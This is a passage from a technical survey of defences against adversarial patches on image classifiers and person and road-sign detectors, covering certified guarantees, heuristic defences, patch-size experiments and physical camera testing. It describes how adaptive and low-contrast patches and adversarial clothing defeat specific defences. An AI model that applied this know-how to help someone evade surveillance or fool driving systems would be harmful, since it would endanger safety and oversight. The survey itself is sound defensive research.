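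PatchCensor hides regions of an image inside a vision transformer by stopping the other tiles from using information from them, so it needs no retraining. Huang and colleagues tested it with patches covering 0.4% to 25% of the image. The share of images they could verify fell as the patch grew.

They also found that voting works less well when the object is small in the image, as distant objects are. They shrank CIFAR-10 pictures inside a border and repeated the vote on strips. Once the pictures were 20 pixels wide instead of 32, most strips showed too little of the object to identify it. The typical lead fell below the 16 votes needed to certify against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, and certified accuracy dropped sharply.

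*ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combines masking with pruning. Han and colleagues observed that patches produce strong, tightly clustered activity in a network's first layer. Their classifier keeps only the most active positions in that layer, up to a fifth of them, and the defender masks only the parts of the image that feed those positions. This cuts the number of masks to fewer than 100 and removes many stray labels that would otherwise block a certificate. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 60.4% against a patch covering 1% of the image, 48.7% at 5% and 42.7% at 8%. The guarantee is weaker than PatchCensor's because, as Han and colleagues say, rare images may violate one of its assumptions.

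### Certifying images that fail under some masks

PatchCensor's rule cannot certify an image if the classifier gets it wrong under even one mask, and larger masks cause more such errors. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, call these images inconsistent. Their method, HiCert, can certify many of them by also using the classifier's confidence.

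HiCert certifies an image if every wrong label predicted for a masked copy has a confidence below a threshold, such as 0.8. In use, it raises an alarm if any masked copy's label differs from the full image's label, or matches it with a confidence below the threshold.

This works because one of the masks hides the patch. If an attacked image gets a wrong label but the classifier is right under that mask, the two labels disagree and the alarm goes off, as in PatchCensor. If the classifier is also wrong under that mask, its confidence is low, and the attacker cannot raise it because the patch is hidden. This low confidence triggers the alarm even if the two labels agree.

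The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for each kind of guarantee.

| Defence | Guarantee | Patch covers 2% of image | 8% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | right label | 62.1% | 46.1% | 20.5% |
| ScaleCert | right label or alarm | 55.4% | 42.7% | – |
| PatchCensor's rule | right label or alarm | 69.3% | – | about 47% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | right label or alarm | 82.0% | – | over 73% |

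ScaleCert uses an older network than the others, so its row understates what its method could do. The last two rows come from the HiCert experiments, which ran PatchCensor's rule and HiCert's on the same network with patches of up to 112 pixels. At 112 pixels, PatchCensor's rule kept 65.6% of the certified accuracy it had at 16 pixels, and HiCert's kept more than 90%.

HiCert's certified accuracy of 82.0% is close to the network's clean accuracy of 82.5%, but HiCert raises many false alarms. With masks for a patch covering 2% of the image, it raised an alarm on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly, compared with 16.0% for PatchCensor's rule. Only 42.4% of all images had a certificate from HiCert and also triggered no alarm when clean, compared with 69.3% for PatchCensor's rule. If the threshold were set to 1, HiCert would certify every image and raise an alarm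 on every image, so this kind of certified accuracy means little without the false-alarm rate.

In the HiCert experiments, Zhou and colleagues attacked both rules with optimised patches of three sizes. At every size, they caused a wrong label without triggering an alarm from PatchCensor's rule on more than a quarter of the ImageNet images. With 32-pixel patches, they succeeded on almost all the images that the rule could not certify.

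### Forcing the alarm

The guarantee of "right label or alarm" does not protect against an attacker who wants to trigger the alarm. A sticker that would fool the undefended classifier sets off the alarm instead, for as long as it is in view. In their paper on CostCert, Zhou and colleagues criticise certified detection for frequently resorting to a fall-back procedure.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. At a checkpoint, the alarm may bring a guard, so a person who wore a patch to go unnoticed attracts attention instead. For driving assistance, Huang and colleagues suggest the system could hand over to the driver or do something cautious. But then anyone who prints a patch can make passing cars slow down or hand over control, and drivers who get constant alarms may start to ignore them.

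### When the patch size is unknown

All these certificates for classifiers need an upper limit on the patch size. The iterative black-box defence of 2023 was an early attempt to avoid this requirement. It estimated the patch size in each incoming image by comparing it with masks of different sizes, then ran an existing certified defence with that estimate.

This requires the defender to assume that the estimate of the patch's size is accurate, instead of assuming the size itself. The attacker designs the patch and can try to make it look smaller than it is. An estimate one pixel too small can void PatchCleanser's proof.

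### Certificates for images that may already be attacked

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images. A user with a photograph from a live camera doesn't know whether it is clean, and wants to know whether to trust its label.

PatchCleanser cannot certify its label for a photograph if a patch has changed the classifier's answer. The classifier gives a different answer when a mask hides the patch than it does for the full image, so the photograph fails the test for a certificate. The defence may still return the right label, but the user has no proof that it is right.

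Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, provide a proof by an indirect route, which they take from earlier work on image segmentation. An attacked photograph differs from its clean original only inside one patch-sized region. Pasting the original pixels back into that region would restore it, and this is itself a change that a patch could make. So if no further patch can change the defence's answer, restoring the original cannot change it either, and the attacked photograph has the same answer as the clean one. (That answer may still be wrong, if the classifier misreads the clean photograph.)

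The defence must now withstand two patches, the attacker's and an imaginary one that restores the original image, so MRCert checks combinations of up to four masks. In a test on 500 attacked ImageNet photographs, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of those that the classifier mislabelled because of a 16-pixel patch, and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them at either size.

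MRCert can also establish in advance that a clean image and all its patched versions will receive certificates. This held for 38.7% of ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches and 15.6% with 32-pixel patches. Zhou and colleagues note that MRCert's condition for this is the same as PatchCURE's condition for withstanding two patches. No image met that condition once each patch was 48 pixels wide, or 5% of the image. MRCert therefore offers a stronger guarantee than CostCert and HiCert, but only against small patches.

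### Guarantees for object detectors

A person who wants to avoid a surveillance camera has to fool an object detector, not a classifier. The research group that built PatchCleanser also built two certified defences for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Both defences cover only hiding attacks, not attacks that create false boxes.

DetectorGuard (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary detector alongside a robust classifier of the PatchGuard type, which scans the image and marks places that seem to contain an object. The system raises an alarm if the classifier marks a place where the detector finds nothing. This guarantees that, for a certified object, no patch within the threat model can suppress both the detector's box and the alarm.

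ObjectSeeker (2022) guarantees that the detector will still produce a box on a certified object when a patch is present. It divides the image with many horizontal and vertical lines. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side, and finally it pools the boxes from all the copies. A patch that lies entirely on one side of a line has no effect on the copy in which that side is blank. An object is certified if, for every possible patch position, at least one patch-free copy still produces a box on it. The defence can run without knowing the patch size, which is needed only to determine which objects are certified.

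In Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker reached 68–71% AP in tests with one to three patches. PAD and NutNet, two heuristic defences that look for suspicious regions and cover them, stayed above 80%.

The certified defences performed worse against the attacks in the benchmark, but these figures do not show that they are less robust. A better attack could lower a measured AP by any amount, and PAD and NutNet have no guarantee to limit the drop. The 68–71% is also a measured result, while the guaranteed figure is the share of objects with a certificate, which has to be calculated separately.

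AP also does not measure what the two certified defences guarantee. It scores boxes, so an alarm from DetectorGuard does not by itself raise the score. A box around a person's legs can satisfy ObjectSeeker's certificate, but AP counts that box as an error if it covers less than half of the true box.

### Patterns that cover the whole body

None of these certificates covers a person dressed from neck to ankle in an adversarial pattern. The irregular outline is not the main obstacle, because PatchCensor's proof extends to any shape that fits inside a rectangle of limited size. HiCert can also handle rectangles of any proportions, or two separate patches, and its certified accuracy changes by no more than about 2%.

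A square large enough to enclose a 150-pixel-tall person covers 13% of a 416 × 416 image. That is well within the range that Huang and colleagues tested, so the share of the image covered is not the obstacle either.

Adversarial clothing is difficult to defend against because the pattern covers the object itself. A mask that hides all the clothes also hides nearly all of the wearer, so the model reports no person. A successful attack produces the same output on the full image, so the two outputs agree and a rule like PatchCensor's raises no alarm. ObjectSeeker fails for a similar reason, because any line with all the clothes on one side also has most of the person on that side.

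Under the usual threat model, no defence could do much better. The attacker may choose every pixel in the region, so they can copy the street behind the person and leave no visible person to detect. Real clothes cannot do this, because they fold as the wearer moves, show the same print against every background, and leave the head and hands uncovered. A certificate for clothes might be possible if its threat model limited what the fabric can show. The defences above set no such limit, so the only evidence for adversarial clothes comes from attacks that researchers have tried.

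## Why heuristic defences weaken: digital experiments on patch size

Heuristic defences have no proof, so nobody can calculate the patch size at which one stops working. We can still examine the assumptions about patches behind each defence, whether a larger patch would fit them, and what happened when researchers varied the size. Most either find the patch and erase it or reduce unusual activity inside the network. A few add trained pixels to the image.

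### Finding a patch and erasing it

A find-and-erase defence marks suspicious pixels in an image, then covers, blurs or repaints them before passing the image to an ordinary detector. The detector does not need to be retrained. These defences differ mainly in how they decide which pixels are suspicious.

Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS), from 2019, treats sharp changes between neighbouring pixels as the sign of a patch. If g(x) measures the change at each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the defence replaces the image x with

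x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ g(x))

where λ sets the strength of the smoothing. Even areas such as a wall or the sky stay almost as they were, and busy areas turn dark.

Jedi and IDBD (Information Distribution Based Defense) use entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values in a small window are. If pᵢ is the share of pixels in the window with the value i, the entropy is

H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A window with a single shade has an entropy of 0, and one in which all 256 shades are equally common has an entropy of 8. IDBD selects windows with high entropy, then checks them by adding up the pixel gradients inside. Jedi maps high-entropy spots, uses a neural network called an autoencoder to fill in the rest of the patch's outline, and then repaints the area from its surroundings.

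These signals depend on scale. If an attacker prints the same pattern one and a half times as large, its colours change only about two thirds as fast from one pixel to the next, and a window of fixed size contains fewer of its details. The patch stands out less, although it covers more of the person.

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, state the usual assumption that patches "occupy a small region of the image while differing statistically from clean content". PatchBlock cuts the image into windows 50 pixels wide and measures how much information each shares with its neighbours. It then splits the windows into smaller and smaller groups according to their measurements, and treats those that end up alone after few splits as outliers. A small patch produces a few odd windows, which soon end up alone, but a large one produces many that resemble each other, so isolating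 any of them should take more splits. The algorithm also treats a fixed share of the windows as outliers, so a patch that fills more than that share would stay partly intact. PatchBlock raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 3% to 69% against the patch of Brown and colleagues, but the tests did not vary the patch size.

### Learning what patches look like

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a network to recognise patches instead of choosing a trait by hand. Their defence, SAC, first marks every pixel that the network classes as part of a patch. An attacker may disturb this mask, so SAC then completes it by assuming that the patch is a square with a side from a fixed list (25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels for everyday photographs). For each size s, it compares every possible s × s square with the first mask and erases the whole square if the two differ in at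 most γs² pixels, where γ is a chosen tolerance.

When the true patch is a square whose side s is on the list, and the first mask is wrong in at most γs² pixels, the true patch is one of the squares that pass, so the defence is certain to erase all of it. This guarantee does not cover a patch well above the largest listed size. If the network perfectly marks a square patch of side L, a 125-pixel square inside it differs from the mask in L² − 125² pixels, which is more than 125² once L reaches 177. The tolerance γ must be below 1, because at 1 even an empty mask would match every square and the defence would erase all of a clean image. The completion step therefore finds no square for patches of 177 pixels or more, however well the first step worked. For patches of unknown shape, Liu and colleagues also erase whatever the first mask marks, but an attacker can disturb that mask.

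Against 100 × 100 patches, SAC kept an AP of 45.0%, averaged over all object classes, compared with 49.0% on clean images and about 14% without a defence. Its network was trained on patches of the same size.

NAPGuard is a detector trained to draw boxes around patches, and Adyolo adds "patch" as an extra class to a YOLO detector. PAD needs no training on patches. It marks regions that share little information with their surroundings and respond differently to image compression, then finds the edges of those regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects.

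NutNet and DIFFender rely on generative models, which learn to produce images. NutNet splits the picture into tiles and runs them through an autoencoder trained to reconstruct only ordinary image content. Where the reconstruction fails, NutNet treats the area as a patch and fills it with grey. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, with one text prompt to locate the patch and another to restore what it hid.

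All find-and-erase defences assume that the detector can still detect the object without the erased part. For the person 1.8 m tall in a box 0.6 m wide, the baseline patch is 38 cm across. If it sits in the middle of the box, an 11 cm strip remains on each side, joining the upper body to the legs. If the patch's sides are one and a half times as long, it is 57 cm across and the strips are only 1.5 cm wide. A perfect eraser would then leave a head and shoulders, a blank band, and a pair of legs. The pieces above and below the band each fill about a third of the box. Finding only one of them counts as a miss, because a correct box must overlap the true one by more than half.

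DIFFender's repainting could in principle avoid this problem, but it has to invent the missing torso from what remains.

### Damping unusual features, or adding a frame

Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) leaves the image alone and acts inside the network. At each location, a convolutional network holds a list of numbers, called a feature vector, that describes that part of the picture. Vectors under a patch are usually longer than elsewhere, so FNC sets a maximum length c and shortens any vector f that exceeds it:

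f′ = f × min(1, c / ‖f‖)

where ‖f‖ is the length of f. FNC needs no estimate of the patch size, and nothing gets erased.

However, the defence limits the length of the vector at each location but not the number of locations a patch can influence. An attacker who controls N locations can contribute vectors with a combined length of N × c. Making the patch 1.5 times as wide raises N by a factor of about 2.25, so the attacker can exert the same total influence with vectors less than half as long, without needing an extreme value at any location.

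APE (Adversarial Patch-feature Energy) combines the two approaches. It uses outlying features in several layers of the network to find suspicious regions, then clips the first layer's features only inside those regions. A larger patch can therefore weaken it at either step. Zmask measures how many standard deviations each feature lies from its normal value and hides the pixels that correspond to the most extreme features.

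The Universal Defensive Frame (UDF) adds the same trained frame to every image. Training alternates between optimising the frame and optimising an attacking patch, so that the frame counteracts the patch. A related defence blends a trained noise image into the whole picture. Neither defence has to find the patch or hide the person. But the frame stays the same when the patch grows, and it can only counteract patches no stronger than those it was trained against. This is a reason to expect UDF to weaken as patches grow, though the size experiment described below did not include it.

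### Two early defences under adaptive attack

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues defeated LGS as part of a wider test that covered three patch sizes and another early defence, Digital Watermarking. Digital Watermarking calculates how strongly the classifier's error depends on each pixel and covers areas where many pixels have a large effect. The covering step has no usable gradient, so Chiang and colleagues ran the defence normally but calculated the attack's pixel adjustments as if the defence left the image unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of the defended ImageNet classifiers.

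| Defence and attack | 42 × 42 | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS, attack ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS, adaptive attack | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking, attack ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking, adaptive attack | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The largest patch has about twice the area of the smallest. Under attacks that did not account for LGS, the classifier lost less than a tenth of its accuracy when the area doubled. Adaptive attacks left little accuracy even with the smallest patch, and doubling the area removed more than three quarters of what remained. Testing with only the weaker attack would therefore have led to the conclusion that patch size hardly mattered.

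### The size experiment on FNC

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of patch size, on FNC, which they chose as a typical defence that does not depend on patch size. They used it to protect Faster R-CNN on the INRIA Person dataset, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, and attacked with the person-hiding method of Thys and colleagues. They increased the side of the patch from the baseline of 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box to 0.3 times, so the largest patch has 2.25 times the area of the baseline patch.

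At each patch size, the digital experiments tested three patterns on the defended detector: random noise, a patch optimised on the undefended detector, and a patch optimised on the detector and FNC together. For comparison, they also tested the patch optimised on the undefended detector against that same detector.

At the baseline patch size, the detector defended by FNC had an AP above 53% against every pattern, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. As the patch grew, the defended detector's AP stayed above 60% against patches made without knowledge of FNC, but fell quickly against adaptive patches, which were made with that knowledge. When the patch's side was 1.5 times the baseline length, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the defended detector under its strongest attack and the undefended detector.

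Zhang and colleagues gave every patch a resolution of 300 × 300 pixels, whatever its size in the picture, so that larger patches would not give the attacker more values to optimise. This does not quite hold the attacker's freedom constant, because the software shrinks the patch to fit the person. On someone 150 pixels tall, the baseline patch fills about 32 × 32 pixels of the image and the largest about 47 × 47, so the largest patch alters more than twice as many of the pixels the detector receives.

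The result is consistent with an attacker keeping each feature vector below FNC's limit and using more of them. However, Zhang and colleagues measured AP and did not report the lengths of the vectors, so the larger patches may have worked for another reason. Hiding more of the body may have contributed, but it can't explain the whole fall in AP, because random noise hides the body just as well and did far less damage. The experiment shows that a defence with no built-in patch size can still depend heavily on size, but it tested only one defence on one detector, so it doesn't measure how fast the others weaken.

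### The 2025 benchmark

The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues covers many more defences, though it tests size less directly. They combined 13 attacks with 11 detectors to make 94 patches, running eight of the attacks on every detector and the rest on one or two. They pasted each patch into 1,000 images from INRIA Person and COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, which gave 94,000 images of 416 × 416 pixels. In the hiding attacks, every labelled person carries a patch.

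Nine of the eleven defences are heuristic. The table gives their AP for detecting people under hiding attacks, averaged over all detectors, along with the lowest result and the average on clean images. Zheng and colleagues tested the two certified defences separately, with fewer attacks.

| Defence | Mean AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack | AP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 89.4% |
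| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | 91.4% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 92.7% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% | 86.6% |
| Adyolo | 63.1% | 26.6% | 92.7% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 92.7% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 87.9% |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% | 91.0% |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | 86.6% |
| No defence | 30.7% | – | 92.7% |

The averages of the first three are too close to rank them. NutNet has the best worst-case result and takes 71 milliseconds per image, whereas PAD takes about 30 seconds, far too long for a live camera. Zheng and colleagues used LGS only to locate patches and then covered them as the other defences do, so the LGS figures do not describe the original defence. They considered smoothing too weak against modern patches, whose makers already penalise sharp changes between pixels.

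These patches target the detectors, not the defences, so an adaptive attacker could do better. The benchmark tests adaptive attacks separately.

### Better located, worse detected

Zheng and colleagues also varied the patch size and found that the defences located larger patches more accurately but protected the person less well. They measured location accuracy by the overlap between the defence's mask and the patch, calculated as for bounding boxes, and protection by AP.

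They do not explain why AP falls when location improves. The two measures can diverge because AP depends on how well the detector can still recognise the person, while overlap only measures how well the mask fits the patch. A mask that fits exactly scores 100% even if it hides most of the body. As patches grow, even a perfect mask removes more of the information used to detect the person.

When the patch is larger, the mask can also cover a greater share of it and still leave a larger area visible. Suppose a defence covers 70% of the baseline patch, which fills 13% of the person's box. The uncovered part fills about 4% of the box. If the same defence covers 80% of a patch that fills 30% of the box, the uncovered part fills 6% of the box.

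Masks can also extend beyond the patch. PAD often marked large areas of background along with the patch, while SAC usually produced smaller masks that stayed within the patch. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that NutNet covered a noticeable area outside the patch in nearly every image and PAD did so in about nine out of ten, and that some of these areas contained faces.

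In the benchmark, how accurately a defence located the patch was only loosely related to how well it protected the detector. Against the patches of Thys and colleagues, NAPGuard's masks had a 65% overlap with the patch and NutNet's only 21%, but AP was almost the same (74.4% with NAPGuard and 72.3% with NutNet). NutNet covered a lot of harmless background, which lowers the overlap but seldom hides a person.

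If the hole itself contributes to the loss in detection accuracy, filling it more convincingly should help. Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and repainted fillings and found no substantial difference overall. Jing and colleagues got a different result with their own defence, SATED, which locates patches more precisely. On YOLOv8, repainting the area with a modern image generator gave an AP of 92.6% against one patch and 91.8% against another, while filling it with black gave about 79% for both, a difference of about 13 points. The effect of the hole at each patch size is still unknown. It could be measured by pasting plain black squares of increasing size onto clean photographs and comparing the AP with that of each defence.

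AP also falls with patch size when there is no defence, because larger patches make the attack stronger. A defended detector can therefore do worse against larger patches even if the defence helps as much as before, or more. To tell whether the defence itself has weakened, one has to compare the defended and undefended detectors at the same patch size, as Zhang and colleagues did for FNC.

### Unfamiliar patches and patches that blend in

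Some failures that seem to be caused by patch size are caused by limited training data. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their own, more varied patches and tested them on two attacks kept out of the training data. AdvCloak is a rectangular patch, while AdvTshirt is designed for a T-shirt and covers a larger area than the patch of Thys and colleagues. Retraining raised SAC's AP from 4% to 71% against AdvCloak and from 34% to 64% against AdvTshirt. SAC had therefore failed against AdvCloak mostly because the patch was unfamiliar. NAPGuard gained about 21 points against each attack. Adyolo gained 29 points against AdvTshirt but only 4 against AdvCloak, where its AP was still only 22%.

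An attacker can also make a patch harder to find by making it look natural. Most defences improved AP by less than 10 points against the benchmark's two attacks that use pictures of dogs, and SAC hardly changed it. Researchers had thought natural patches were harder to find because they have less fine, high-frequency detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in this detail between natural and garish patches, and argue that natural ones are hard to find because they differ from the examples the defences were trained on.

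At these sizes, patches that blend in are weaker attacks. Without a defence, the dog patches left AP at 71% to 73%, whereas the patch of Thys and colleagues reduced it to 34%. A larger natural patch might regain some of that strength and still be hard to find, but the benchmark does not break down its results for natural patches by size.

### Defences from 2026

SATED, a defence by Jing and colleagues, uses a multimodal language model, which can process both images and text. Its written prompt still defines an adversarial patch as limited in area, and also as meant to mislead and unrelated in content and style to the rest of the scene. The model searches the image for anything that fits this description and checks whether it belongs in the scene after all. The model then gives the position of any patch to a segmentation model, which outlines the patch, and writes an instruction for an image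 generator, which repaints the area.

Jing and colleagues tested six defences against patches of two sizes on semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The patches targeted a model called BiSeNet. The smaller patch covers 2% of a full-size photograph from the Cityscapes dataset, and the larger one covers 9%. The scores below are the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

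| Defence | 150 × 300 patch | 300 × 600 patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 40.6% |
| LGS | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| SAC | 58.5% | 50.1% |
| Jedi | 51.7% | 43.8% |
| PAD | 55.5% | 50.2% |
| NutNet | 52.3% | 43.9% |
| SATED | 62.0% | 52.8% |

Every defence scored lower with the larger patch, even though they all found every patch. (A patch counts as found if the mask covers at least half of it.) The benchmark showed the same pattern on a different task. But relative to the undefended model, every defence did better against the larger patch. SATED gained 12 points against the large patch and 7 against the small one, while Jedi and NutNet scored below the undefended model against the small patch and above it against the large one. Erasing harmless areas reduces accuracy whatever the patch size, so a defence may do more damage than a weak patch.

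*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which is intended to work at any patch size. Three of the researchers behind the FNC experiment worked on it. ASD uses a wavelet transform, which separates an image into fine, medium and coarse detail while keeping track of where each detail is. It then blurs every place where the contrast at any scale exceeds a threshold. If enlarging a pattern makes its fine detail coarser, the pattern can still exceed the threshold at a coarser scale.

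At coarse scales, ASD might blur the whole of a small or distant person, because the person's outline is itself a coarse detail. The system therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, one unblurred and three that use progressively coarser scales, and pools the boxes. The detector was also adversarially trained against faint changes to the whole image, as a later section explains.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues added ASD and seven older defences to the same adversarially trained detectors and attacked each combination adaptively. The table compares AdvPatch, the patch by Thys and colleagues, with the larger AdvTshirt.

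| Added defence | Faster R-CNN, AdvPatch | Faster R-CNN, AdvTshirt | FCOS, AdvPatch | FCOS, AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 9.6% | 30.5% | 7.2% |
| FD-JPEG | 52.6% | 8.0% | 28.6% | 6.2% |
| IDBD | 48.2% | 8.5% | 29.1% | 7.0% |
| SAC | 55.5% | 9.0% | 31.0% | 7.4% |
| Jedi | 72.0% | 30.2% | 37.2% | 18.2% |
| APE | 58.3% | 42.0% | 58.9% | 27.4% |
| LGS | 63.3% | 35.4% | 41.9% | 13.3% |
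| NAPGuard | 82.1% | 36.8% | 64.6% | 10.3% |
| ASD | 88.0% | 62.0% | 77.5% | 49.0% |

(FD-JPEG uses image compression to remove faint adversarial noise, and its designers did not intend it for patches.)

AP is lower against AdvTshirt in every row, on both detectors. ASD has the highest AP throughout. On Faster R-CNN it lost 26 points between the two attacks, which Zhang, Chang and colleagues describe as a much smaller drop than those of the other defences. This is true for most of them, but LGS lost only slightly more (28 points) and APE lost less (16 points).

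How much each defence helps depends on the detector. On Faster R-CNN, NAPGuard adds about 27 points against either patch. On FCOS, it adds 34 points against AdvPatch but only 3 against AdvTshirt. APE adds far more against AdvTshirt, the larger patch, than against AdvPatch on Faster R-CNN, but less on FCOS. FNC's benefit disappears as the patch grows, but the same cannot be assumed for every defence, or even for the same defence on another detector. This comparison also isolates patch size less well than the FNC experiment, because AdvTshirt both enlarges the patch and bends it like cloth.

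ASD has a weakness that affects every defence that relies on patches standing out. In one adaptive attack, Zhang, Chang and colleagues confined the pixel values of an AdvPatch to a band 17% as wide as the full range, so that its contrast stayed below ASD's threshold. The resulting dull pattern had less contrast than ordinary parts of a photograph, but it still reduced the AP of a normally trained Faster R-CNN with ASD to 58.8%, while an attack that used the full range of colours reduced it only to 71.7%. Such a pattern can contain only about 44 shades, so its entropy cannot exceed about 5.5 out of a possible 8, which might help it to evade Jedi as well. The dull pattern failed against the adversarially trained detector, where AP stayed at 92.7%. ASD's good results therefore depend on the detector's resistance to low-contrast patterns.

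Larger patches did not always do more damage in these experiments. On a third detector, YOLOv8, adversarial training alone gave an AP of 38.3% against AdvPatch and 43.5% against AdvTshirt. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that attacks on vision-language models generally succeeded more often as the patch grew, but not with every increase in size. A larger patch is never weaker when the attack is the best possible at each size, but an attacker's optimisation may stop well short of that.

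## How physical tests are run and what digital tests leave out

In all the tests of heuristic defences so far, software pasted the patch into the image. An attacker who wants to walk past a camera has to print the pattern, and the camera records something different from the file the attacker optimised. This difference usually weakens the attack, but the camera can also weaken the defence. Because the attack is usually weaker, some researchers argue that a defence that succeeds digitally should also succeed in front of a camera.

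### What happens to a patch between the file and the photograph

A patch loses fine detail when photographed from a distance, because each pixel of the photograph records the average colour of several pixels of the design. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that this averaging weakens the attack, and that shrinking an image in software has the same effect. On a person 150 pixels tall, for example, the 38 cm baseline patch from the FNC experiment shrinks from 300 × 300 pixels to about 32 × 32. Each pixel that reaches the detector is then an average of nearly 90 pixels of the design, so details much smaller than a centimetre disappear.

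A digital test includes this loss if the software shrinks the patch to the right size, but simple digital tests leave out most other changes. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and the same ink looks different in sunlight, in shade and under a lamp. A flat patch looks narrower when its wearer turns, and at 60 degrees from head-on it looks half as wide. Folds in the cloth hide parts of the pattern. The camera then adjusts brightness and colour balance, adds noise and compresses the file. These steps differ between cameras, and Bagley and colleagues note that the choice of camera can significantly affect an attack.

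### How attackers allow for these changes

The basic method is still to average over random transformations, as Brown and colleagues did for the toaster sticker, now usually including changes in brightness, contrast and noise. The resulting patch may be weaker in any single condition than one made for that condition alone, but it works in more conditions.

Attackers also add penalties to the quantity they minimise. The smoothness penalty, called total variation, is

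TV(p) = Σ √[(pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

where pᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pixel in column i and row j. The sum is small when neighbouring pixels are similar, and such a pattern loses less when the camera averages them. For printability, Thys and colleagues measured how far each pixel's colour lies from the nearest colour in a list C that a printer can produce, and added up the distances:

NPS(p) = Σ min over c in C of |pᵢ,ⱼ − c|

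Bagley and colleagues built patches from flat blocks of colour with hard edges. During optimisation, their method groups similar neighbouring pixels and keeps adjusting the groups' borders and colours. Averaging neighbouring pixels changes a flat block only at its edges, so the pattern survives a wider range of distances. They report that these patches worked better than earlier designs, both in digital tests and in front of a camera.

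Clothes need more elaborate models. One method bends the pattern by moving a few control points at random and stretching the rest smoothly between them. Another renders a three-dimensional model of a dressed person from many angles and places it in front of photographs of real scenes. Zhang and colleagues also shifted the texture at random by up to a tenth of its width and height during optimisation, because a garment never sits on a real body exactly as it does on the model.

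### Ways of testing with a real camera

Filming a printed patch is the most realistic test, but *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) notes that such tests are slow and usually small. They also vary in angle, lighting, distance and sometimes the printer, so results from different papers are not directly comparable. A video easily provides hundreds of frames, but frames taken moments apart show the same person, patch and light. Six hundred frames from a few videos therefore provide much less evidence than 600 separate attempts.

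Bagley and colleagues made the test easier to repeat by replacing people with life-sized cardboard cut-outs and paper patches with a digital screen. A cut-out keeps the same pose, and the screen can show one patch after another in the same place. However, a screen produces its own light and has no ink, so this method cannot show how a printed patch behaves in shade. The lack of ink also meant that their main method did not need the printability penalty.

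Researchers can also test their defences on a shared set of photographs, such as the APRICOT dataset, which contains about 1,000 pictures of printed patches in real scenes. But the patches in those photographs are fixed, so nobody can adapt them to a new defence.

### The REAP road-sign benchmark

REAP is a benchmark of 14,651 road signs that falls between digital and physical tests. Its software inserts patches into real street photographs, but fits each one to the pose and lighting of a particular sign.

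To estimate each sign's pose, the software finds up to four reference points on its outline, such as its corners. Hingun and colleagues checked these points by eye and corrected mistakes. The points determine how a flat square on the sign would look from the camera's position, so the patch tilts and shrinks with the sign.

For the lighting, each sign has two numbers, α and β, and the patch P becomes

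P′ = αP + β

Here α sets the contrast and β the brightness. The software estimates both from the sign's pixel values. It sets β to the 20th percentile of those values, and α to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. Suppose the 20th percentile is 0.1 and the 80th is 0.4 for a sign in deep shade, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then β is 0.1 and α is 0.3, so a patch whose pixel values originally ranged from 0 to 1 now has values from 0.1 to 0.4.

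To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch. The pixel values of the rendered patches typically differed from those in the photographs by about 0.11.

They then attacked three detectors with patches meant to hide a sign or change its label. Each attack used one 10 × 10 inch patch, one 10 × 20 inch patch, or two 10 × 20 inch patches, which cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of a 36-inch stop sign. For comparison, they also ran a simple digital test of the kind common in earlier work, pasting one clean synthetic image of each sign onto random backgrounds. The table gives the attack success rates on undefended detectors, using the version of REAP that groups signs into 11 classes by shape and size.

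| Patch | Faster R-CNN, simple test | Faster R-CNN, REAP | YOLOF, simple test | YOLOF, REAP | DINO, simple test | DINO, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 in | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 in | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| two 10 × 20 in | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

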